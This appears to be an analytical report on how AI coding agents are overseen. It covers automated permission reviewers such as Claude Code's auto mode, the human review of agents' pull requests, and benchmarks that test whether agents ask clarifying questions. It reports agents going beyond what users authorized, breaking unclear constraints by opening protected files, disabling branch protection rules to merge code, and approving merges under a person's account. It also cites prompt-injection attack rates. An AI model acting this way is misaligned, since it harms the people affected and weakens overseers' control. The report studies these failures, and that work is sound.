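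That 17% is about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune part of the reviewer, which tends to make the result look better.

Tuning the reviewer involved a trade-off between safety and convenience. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. On its own, the first stage missed only 6.6% of the overstepping actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage removed most of these false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

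Whether this was a good trade depends on whose losses count. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes the losses from the shop example ($2,000 for the user and $8,000 for customers), and that each false alarm costs the user $0.50 in time and computing.

| Per 10,000 actions | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 850, costing $425 | 40, costing $20 |
| Expected loss to the user | $132 | $340 |
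| Expected loss to everyone | $660 | $1,700 |
| Total, counting the user's losses | $557 | $360 |
| Total, counting everyone's losses | $1,085 | $1,720 |

The user does better with both stages, but the user and the customers together do better with the first stage alone. This conflict exists whenever a false alarm costs between about $0.26 and $1.28. Replacing the user with a reviewer therefore doesn't remove the problem of losses that fall on outsiders. Users read too few prompts because they don't bear those losses, and a vendor that tunes its reviewer to please users will make it too lenient for the same reason.

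Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June in which users approved actions manually with sessions run in auto mode. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode ones. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

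However, users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommended manual approval for sensitive work, where serious harm is easier to cause. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, both modes would have had the same amount of serious harm per session. Broad allow rules may also explain part of the gap, because they let commands skip the prompt in manual mode, while auto mode suspends them.

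OpenAI's main figures show how rarely its reviewer stops an action. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in the snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside the company, the reviewer checked 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of agents overstepping. If it did equally well on real work, and all seven refusals were correct, it would have missed about one dangerous action among the 10,000. But real cases may be harder to recognize than invented ones. The other 9,280 actions never reached the reviewer, and an agent can still damage a project from inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, or as protection against a model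 that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Tests by outsiders

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the early version of auto mode on instructions like "clean up old branches". Their benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests to maintain software systems. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which things to change, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The researchers checked each of the agent's 253 attempted changes against a known correct answer.

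Auto mode let through 81% of the changes that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all the changes were edits to project files, which skip review. But even among the 160 changes that the reviewer examined, it refused 29.7% of the unauthorized ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than refusing at random.

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and most real work is clearer. Anthropic has also added many rules since. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A more capable model might make that mistake less often, but it can't recover a preference that the user never expressed, so the agent has to ask.

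A later test found that auto mode had a modest benefit. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran coding agents on 682 tasks that each contained a way to do harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. In another 102 tasks, a project tool did damage that its command did not reveal. There, auto mode reduced harm only from 71.6% to 62.7%.

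These figures don't measure auto mode as customers use it. The researchers replaced Anthropic's reviewer model with one from OpenAI, and the runs without approval used a different agent program. They were also promoting a rival method, Caper, which saves a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command with the network disconnected. It then shows a reviewer what changed and restores the snapshot if the reviewer refuses. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the models the same, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. Both reviewers read every command, so the improvement came from better information about what the commands did. A person reading permission prompts might benefit from the same information.

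Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Anthropic reports that none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. The Claude result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. The results are more informative about Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with Full Access. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented over two-thirds of those.

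### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a preview for customers on the Team plan. It gave an option to people who might otherwise have turned off every check. Anthropic said that approving every edit and command meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away", but it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By July 10, all Claude Code users could choose the mode.

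On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Sessions on Enterprise plans and through Anthropic's developer interface stayed in manual mode to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch these sessions to auto mode "in the coming month", but its documentation still listed manual mode as their default in late September.

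In an October 22 update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default. By late November, according to Anthropic, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan and through every cloud provider. The exception is organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, whose sessions still start in manual mode.

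The advice about where to use auto mode loosened over the same period. By September, the documentation did not require isolation for hands-off work in auto mode, though it noted that a sandbox or container adds protection. Anthropic had also strengthened the reviewer, for example by having Claude Code check for unsaved work before a command that might discard it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

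Anthropic could have collected better evidence between August and the later switch for Enterprise customers by comparing the change in serious harm in sessions that had moved to auto mode with the change in sessions that hadn't yet moved. Most users in the first group wouldn't have selected the mode themselves, because the company changed the default on a set date. That would make this comparison much more convincing than the one of flagged sessions from May and June.

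### A better check, or a bad prompt to compare it with

The market has arguably produced something better than the permission prompt. Vendors built reviewers to meet the demand for fewer interruptions, though they could have promoted bypass mode, which needs no second model. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the extra computing its reviewer uses in Claude Code. Its own staff accept the risk too. Willison quotes a statement from a public discussion with two of the company's employees that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there.

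A reviewer can also protect people the user has little reason to think about. Auto mode's rules cover other people's jobs, shared systems and personal data, whether or not the user cares about them. In two incidents inside the company, it caught actions that a tired user might have approved. In one, it stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only billing access from granting full administrative control of the account. In the other, it flagged commands that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs.

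One objection to the vendors' evidence is that they designed both sides of the comparison. Anthropic decided how many prompts Claude Code shows and what they say, then found that people approve them carelessly. Users' frequent rejections of plans suggest that they do push back when a request is worth reading. A fairer experiment would have included a third group that saw only the few actions the reviewer flagged as doubtful, with a description of what each would do. In OpenAI's snapshot, that would have meant seven prompts instead of 720, or a little over two minutes of reading instead of four hours. People might still have approved most of them, but neither company has reported such a test.

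The vendors also profit from the conclusion. In the August announcement, Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave models running for hours, and longer runs use more of what it sells. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but those customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been busier to begin with. None of this makes the 89% wrong, and Anthropic has published unflattering figures too. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. But its incentive gives it less reason to test an improved prompt that might have done better.

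On November 3, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before the agent sent their account's email address over the network. Six days later, it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal of one narrow kind of command, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop. The prompt may have produced mostly false alarms, but Anthropic removed it rather than making it more selective.

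For clearly dangerous commands, the evidence favors the automated reviewer over the prompts that most people were clicking through, even after allowing generously for the artificial workspace. Losing those prompts probably reduced users' safety very little. With ambiguous instructions, however, the reviewer did no better than chance in the one test that focused on them, and auto mode also discourages the agent from asking what the user meant. Anthropic has published how many dangerous commands auto mode stops, but not how many misunderstandings a question would have prevented.

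## Background agents reviewed only when the work is done

Automated reviewers let people leave an agent running in their own terminal. A **background agent** goes further by working on a remote machine while its user does something else, then handing over a finished result. For coding agents, that result is usually a pull request. The user may see nothing before then, so most of the oversight depends on how well somebody reviews the result.

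### From the editor to a remote machine

The first AI coding assistants suggested lines as a programmer typed. Later agents took on whole tasks in the editor or terminal, with the programmer nearby. Cognition opened Devin, an early background agent, to the public in December 2024, and five competitors followed within a year.

| Background agent | Public release | Public pull requests, week of October 26, 2026 | What the count covers |
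|---|---|---|---|
| Devin (Cognition) | December 2024 | 10,623 | Exact |
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | May 2025 | 318,000 | Estimate for the cloud service |
| Copilot coding agent (GitHub) | May 2025 | 12,025 | Exact |
| Jules (Google) | May 2025 | 23,134 | Exact |
| Cursor's cloud agents | May 2025 | 119,000 | Estimate for background agents only |
| Claude Code on the web (Anthropic) | October 2025 | 1.6 million | Estimate for all of Claude Code, including the terminal |

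The counts come from Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which tracks the traces agents leave on public GitHub projects. The counts omit private code, and the Claude Code figure doesn't show how many people use the web version. Weekly pull requests from Copilot's coding agent have fallen from about 45,000 in December 2025 to just over a quarter of that in the latest count.

Agents now account for a large share of work on public code. Amplifying found signs of an agent in 21% of 1,805 recent public pull requests. Treude and Baltes (2026) cite GitHub's figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests in June in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* Background agents seem to be much rarer inside companies. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses records from 22,000 developers up to March, found that agents independently opened under 1% of pull requests.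 AI wrote much of the code in those companies, but a developer usually submitted it.

### Where a background agent can still ask

Suppose the programmer at the online shop wants customers to be able to download their past orders as a spreadsheet. The programmer can describe the task in a GitHub issue and assign it to Copilot's coding agent, or send the task to Devin through Slack, a workplace chat program. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes both methods. The service then copies the shop's code to a remote machine, where the agent edits files and runs tests. There is little need for the agent to ask permission for each command, since most mistakes there damage only the copy.

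The agent could still ask about the task itself. Before starting, it could present a plan and ask whether the spreadsheet should include refunded orders. Halfway through, it might find that the oldest orders have no currency recorded and post a question in the message thread. Or it could leave those orders out and mention this in the pull request, where the programmer can comment and send the agent back to work. By then the agent has made the decision, and the programmer has to notice the note and object.

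In a background run, the programmer may be in a meeting or asleep when the question about currency arrives, so the work has to wait. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) adds that the notification can get buried, and that the agent's saved state can go stale before anyone replies, so that it resumes in a slightly different situation. Newer services can pause an agent with its working memory intact, without using any computing power until the answer arrives, which makes it easier to resume but doesn't remove the delay.

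Questions take up even more of a programmer's time when there are many agents to supervise. Suppose the programmer runs ten agents and each asks one question every two hours. If each question takes 20 seconds to answer, plus five minutes to get back into other work, the questions take up 27 minutes of every hour. With 23 agents, they would take up the whole hour. A programmer running this many agents has good reason to prefer ones that guess, even when the same questions would be well worth answering for someone running only one.

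### Has review moved or disappeared?

None of this would matter much if people checked the finished work as carefully as they would have answered the agent's questions. Researchers disagree about how often people check it, partly because they count reviews differently.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which uses the full pull request histories of a sample of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Developers seem to have often merged agents' work unchecked at first, then started reviewing it as often as they review people's work.

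Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent pull requests. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

This may explain why the figures in Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) look so much worse. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author, in projects that belong to an organization or have at least ten stars. It found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June, and for 56% of a sample of 268 from August. Adding Agarwal and colleagues' 14% and 40.1% gives 54%, which is close to 56%, although the two shares may not cover the same period.

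A different mix of products could explain the increase between Amplifying's samples, even if people were just as careful as before. In the first sample, people had reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's merged pull requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. But in projects where agent and human pull requests could be compared, 28.9% of the agent ones had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human ones. AI did much of this reviewing. The paper's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agent pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

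In those reviews, though, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human work. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks as brief as "thanks" as human review, so the figures show that someone was present but not how closely they read the code.

Even an approval from a person's account may not come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. In the first half of October, all 263 merges into the main version of the code (excluding those by automated dependency tools) had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only such approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to agents, without recording which.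 The engineering team has only three people, but GitHub's approval record would not reveal the same practice at a larger company.

The records can also omit reviews. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool called Delta that lets developers review changes in conversation with an agent. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta's code without pull requests. Treude and Baltes warn that researchers who look for comments on pull requests could mistake such changes for unreviewed ones.

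Much of the review therefore seems to have moved to AI reviewers and to the developers who started the agents. Those developers know what they meant, so they are well placed to catch a misunderstanding. A second person is more useful for catching a risk the developers never considered, such as a download link that exposes one customer's orders to another.

### Larger changes and longer queues

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. The median agent pull request changed 89 lines, compared with 26 for those written without AI. At the 75th percentile, agent pull requests waited almost 18 hours for review to begin, more than five times as long as the others.

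In LinearB's data, teams merged 32.7% of agent pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. On public GitHub, Amplifying reports merge rates of 91.6% for Claude Code, 86.4% for Codex and 68.4% for Copilot. One likely reason for the difference is that a developer who runs Claude Code and submits the result usually wants it merged. LinearB suggests that agents in companies often open pull requests for low-priority tasks, and that nobody takes responsibility for getting them approved. LinearB's data also come largely from 2025, when agents were less capable.

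An agent can have a high merge rate and still need human help. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which most Claude Code pull requests were merged, but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

Faros AI compared the two quarters in which each team used AI least with the two in which it used AI most. The average pull request grew by 51.3% and the median time in review by 441.5%. Merges without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%. Faros AI doesn't make clear whether their number or their share rose. If it was the number, part of the increase came from developers merging 16% more pull requests. If it was the share, a team that used to merge 10% of its pull requests unreviewed would now merge about 13%. Faros AI and LinearB both sell software for managing these problems, and neither comparison shows that AI caused the whole change.

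In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the size and number of AI-driven pull requests strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew. The number of comments per line was far lower for accounts running fleets of agents.

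AI reviewers may not reduce the workload of maintainers, the people responsible for accepting changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that their maintainers ended up with more pull request work overall. Contributors submitted more once the tool was available, which probably explains part of the increase.

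The reviewer is often not the person who ran the agent, so an agent that guesses instead of asking may save its user a minute but add an hour to someone else's review. In an open-source project, the reviewer may be a volunteer who has never met the user. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of surveyed reviewers considered low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a problem, including 25.9% who considered them a major one.

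Unlike the shop's customers, these outsiders can refuse the burden. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code only from its own maintainers. In the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, projects reported adopting restrictions like these more often than any other response. This is some evidence against premise 5, that nothing corrects the market when agents ask too little. But the restrictions also exclude careful contributors, and they give vendors only an indirect reason to build agents that ask better questions.

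### What a pull request cannot catch

A careful reviewer can reject faulty code before it affects any customer, but can't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose the shop gives the remote machine a password to its live order database so the agent can test the spreadsheet on real orders. If the agent deletes orders because they make a test fail, they are gone hours before anyone opens the pull request, and the diff may look normal. If it sends customers' addresses to an outside service to check their format, rejecting the code won't get the addresses back.

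At Bashi AI, agents took actions that the diff didn't show, though Manji doesn't report that these harmed customers. Agents turned off the rules protecting the main version of the code around the time of individual merges. In October, an agent merged a chain of pull requests through unprotected branches in under a minute. A reviewer could not have learned that either had happened by reading the code in those pull requests.

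A remote machine can prevent much of this if it has no live passwords and can't reach the internet, because rejecting the pull request would then undo almost anything the agent could do. Osmani recommends keeping passwords and keys where the agent's code can't reach them. Whoever sets up the machine may therefore do more to prevent irreversible harm than the person who reviews the result.

Even a perfectly isolated agent can waste time. If it misreads the request and builds a download page for the shop's staff instead of its customers, the reviewer will probably notice, but only after the agent has worked on it all night.

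### Approving the plan first

A user can reduce this risk by approving a plan before a long run. Cursor's long-running agents, released in preview in February 2026, propose a plan and wait for approval before they write code. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* explains that a slightly wrong assumption early on can lead to a completely wrong solution. The user approves the plan while still at the keyboard, and the agent can then work for hours without interrupting them.

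Suppose there is a 20% chance that the shop's agent has misread the request. Finding out the next morning costs $40 for eight lost hours and $45 for half an hour spent reviewing useless code, so the expected loss is $17. Reading the plan for five minutes costs $7.50 and, if it catches three out of four misreadings, saves $12.75 on average.

Usage data give this approach indirect support. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently don't approve them automatically. Anthropic also found that Claude took about 12 actions per prompt for users who seemed to be experts in the task and five for novices. Verified success came in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise. This suggests that good direction at the start lets an agent do more on its own. But the study covered only interactive sessions, in which users could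 also correct the agent later, so it can't show how much a single approval achieves.

Cursor reports, without giving figures, that its long-running agents produced substantially larger pull requests in testing, with merge rates comparable to those of other agents. These agents also check each other's work against the plan, so the approval step may not fully explain these results. A better test would run the same background agent on the same tasks with and without plan approval, then compare how much of the work users kept and how much time they spent on it.

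A plan also can't settle questions that nobody foresees. The shop's agent learned about the missing currencies only after it opened the database. If it leaves those orders out of the spreadsheet and says so, the programmer can easily change that in the morning. But it may need to wait before altering the orders themselves.

In the earlier overnight example, waiting was worthwhile for a careful programmer only if the chance of harm was above about 1 in 40. Including the customers' $8,000 loss lowers that threshold to about 1 in 200. If the chance of harm is between those two figures, an agent that serves only its user's interests will go ahead while everyone is asleep.

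## Whether benchmarks and training reward asking

Training largely determines whether an agent running overnight would notice that it had something to ask, and whether it would stop to ask. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behavior that scores well is strengthened. They compare the resulting models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually with automatic scoring. If training and benchmarks both reward finishing without help, developers could end up with agents that rarely ask, even if customers never complained about questions.

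### Why guessing scores better than asking

A typical coding benchmark gives an agent a project's code and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add, then runs tests on the finished code. Suppose one task were to add order histories to a shop's website, and the description didn't say which of two currencies the old prices were in. An agent that picked a currency at random would pass half the time, while one that stopped to ask would always fail because nobody is there to answer.

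Benchmark designers avoid most cases of missing information by writing complete task descriptions, which makes the scores fairer. But then the agent has nothing worth asking about, so giving it a way to ask wouldn't change much. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asked to make sure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that this focus on task completion alone is probably one reason developers keep concentrating on automation.

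The usual design is also cheaper. Tests for existing code can score any number of agents automatically, while a benchmark that rewards questions also needs tasks with realistic gaps in their instructions, correct answers to the agent's questions, and someone to give those answers.

### HiL-Bench and its score for asking

Trinh and colleagues built such a benchmark at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them changes to software and half questions that the agent must answer by querying a database. Annotators put three to five *blockers* into each task. A blocker is a fact that the agent needs but can't find or reasonably guess:

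- **Missing information (42%).** A task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race but doesn't define "quick".
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A task asks about countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries those are.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A task asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent can call a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model to compare the question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question".

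Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts working. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the description of a database task but couldn't look at the database, its questions resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore do badly.

HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the finished work. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The main score combines them:

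Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but if only four of the questions were on target, its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%.

Ask-F1 doesn't account for the cost of a wrong guess. An agent that asked a single good question about this task would score 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50. At $0.50 per question, the 50 questions cost the user $25 and leave one blocker unresolved, while the single question leaves four. If each unresolved blocker causes more than about $8 of rework, the user is better off with the agent that asked 50 questions, despite its lower score.

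### How much agents lose when they have to ask

Trinh and colleagues first gave four models all the missing facts, then withheld them and provided the question tool. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
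| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
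| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The drop in pass rates makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. A model with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once 36% of the time, close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks. The annotators also chose blockers that agents couldn't get past by guessing, excluding even those that a common engineering default would resolve. The results therefore show how well agents handle such blockers, but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

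The models failed for different reasons. OpenAI's asked only one or two questions per task, too few to cover the blockers. Claude asked 4.7 questions per software task, more than the average of 3.6 blockers, but only about a quarter of its questions addressed a blocker. Making Claude ask more often would have helped less than making it better at identifying missing information.

Later models do better. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers in software tasks, about twice GPT-5.4's share, and its pass rate was 32%, compared with 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved less on Opus 4.6, passing 27% of all tasks, up from 24%, while Ask-F1 fell from 44% to 42%. On a newer leaderboard from Scale Labs, the company's research group, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, and GPT-6 Astra is third with 65.32. In Trinh and colleagues' own results, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall pass rate, 29%, and the highest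 overall Ask-F1, 53%.

If asking less is what sells, this improvement is evidence against premise 4, that vendors copy what sells and train their models for it. OpenAI's models had asked the least, and the company could have left them that way. But the scores can't show why the models improved. OpenAI may have trained them to ask better questions, or a generally more capable model may be better at noticing gaps. Scale has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, which makes it easier for developers to train for this test.

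### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then tested whether training could improve an agent's questions. They trained separate versions of Qwen3 32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, on database and software tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received the fraction of blockers it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75. It received no reward for finishing the task correctly.

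The researchers trained each version on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others. Scale AI reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that pass rates also rose. The version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software, and vice versa. The model seems to have learned something general about recognizing when it lacks information, though 30 tasks is a small test.

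The reward determines how sure the agent should be before it asks. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. A wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. If the penalty were 0.55, the threshold would be 50%. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could simply raise the penalty, without deciding which questions users don't need.

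Agents therefore ask poorly partly because of what developers choose to reward. Trinh and colleagues go further and claim that current training doesn't penalize an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. That is probably too sweeping, since Anthropic says it trains Claude to pause when a request is ambiguous.

Every HiL-Bench task has something to ask about, so the experiment also didn't test whether the model could recognize a request that was already complete. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents another way to train agents to ask, tests both vague and clear instructions. The trained agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time overall. Its accuracy on clear instructions must therefore have been below 84%, so it asked unnecessarily about more than 16% of them. A user who usually writes clear instructions might find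 that annoying.

Other recent tests also penalize unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers an agent's precision. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has agents build whole projects from scratch, where one missing requirement can affect the entire design. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks that would reward good questions, but these benchmarks will affect products only if developers train for them or buyers compare the scores.

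### Agents ask least about what they may not do

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of missing information lead agents to ask. They wrote a complete version of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version three times in each of four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

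With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the runs and stayed within the constraints in 98.7%.

| What was unclear | Asked | Finished the task | Stayed within the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
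| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the goal was missing, agents often couldn't continue, and they asked in nearly a third of the runs. When the constraints were unclear, they could finish without asking and usually did. A benchmark that checked only the finished work would have scored the runs with missing constraints slightly higher than those with complete instructions, even though every agent that finished had broken a rule.

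This resembles what one would expect if the market selected mainly against questions that protect outsiders, but an agent that doesn't know about a rule also has little reason to ask about it. In one of these tasks, the complete version required the agent to schedule a meeting without opening certain protected files. The version with missing constraints omitted the ban, described the files neutrally and included an instruction to use any validation material that seemed useful, so it was reasonable for the agent to open them.

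The ambiguous version is a fairer test. Its instructions still prohibited retrieving clearly secret material, but described the protected files as useful for the final submission. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents broke the rules in over half of the runs and asked in only 5.8%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on incomplete instructions for managing computer systems, varying how far the effects of a mistake could spread. This variation had only a weak effect on how often the agents overstepped. An agent that weighed the inconvenience of a question against the possible loss would be much more careful when a mistake could affect many people.

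In AM-Bench, how often a model asked depended heavily on the program running it. When instructions were unclear, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A developer who trains a model to ask therefore can't be sure it will do so in somebody else's product.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed the task, as it would on a standard benchmark. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the same model's average result on the complete instructions. When the instructions lacked a goal, the share of runs that finished without breaking a rule would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they lacked constraints, it would have risen only from 0% to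 3.2%, because the agents rarely asked.

The lack of answers may also have affected how often the agents asked. Huang and colleagues, for example, ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, where a model may reasonably conclude that nobody is available to answer. The low rates of asking are therefore better evidence about unattended runs than about work with a user present.

### How often Claude Code asks in real work

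Claude Code's records show more questions than one might expect from these tests. Anthropic found that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and this gap grew with task complexity.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause rather than assume. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, similarly favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Anthropic says it aims to balance pausing too often against not pausing enough, and it presents the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign of the training's effect.

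This is evidence that Anthropic, a leading vendor, has trained its model to ask while selling it on how long it can work alone. The higher rate of questions on complex tasks is weaker evidence that the training worked, because those tasks contain more decisions and even a badly trained agent might ask more questions about them. If the most complex tasks warranted five times as many questions, an agent that asked only twice as often would miss a larger share of the points where it should ask. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. To measure the effect of the training, the company would have to compare models with and without it on the same tasks.

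Comparing questions with interruptions has a similar problem. Some interruptions have nothing to do with a missing question, such as the 7% in which the user already had enough help to continue alone and the 5% in which the user had changed the requirements. But a well-timed question might have prevented some of the 32% in which the user supplied missing context or a correction, even if Claude had asked many other questions.

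Anthropic's list of common reasons for stopping also helps show which stops could disappear without harm.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What could make the stop unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user states a preference in advance, or the choice doesn't matter |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent can run the test itself |
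| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user writes a clearer request |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | The user grants access beforehand |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The user has already authorized it |

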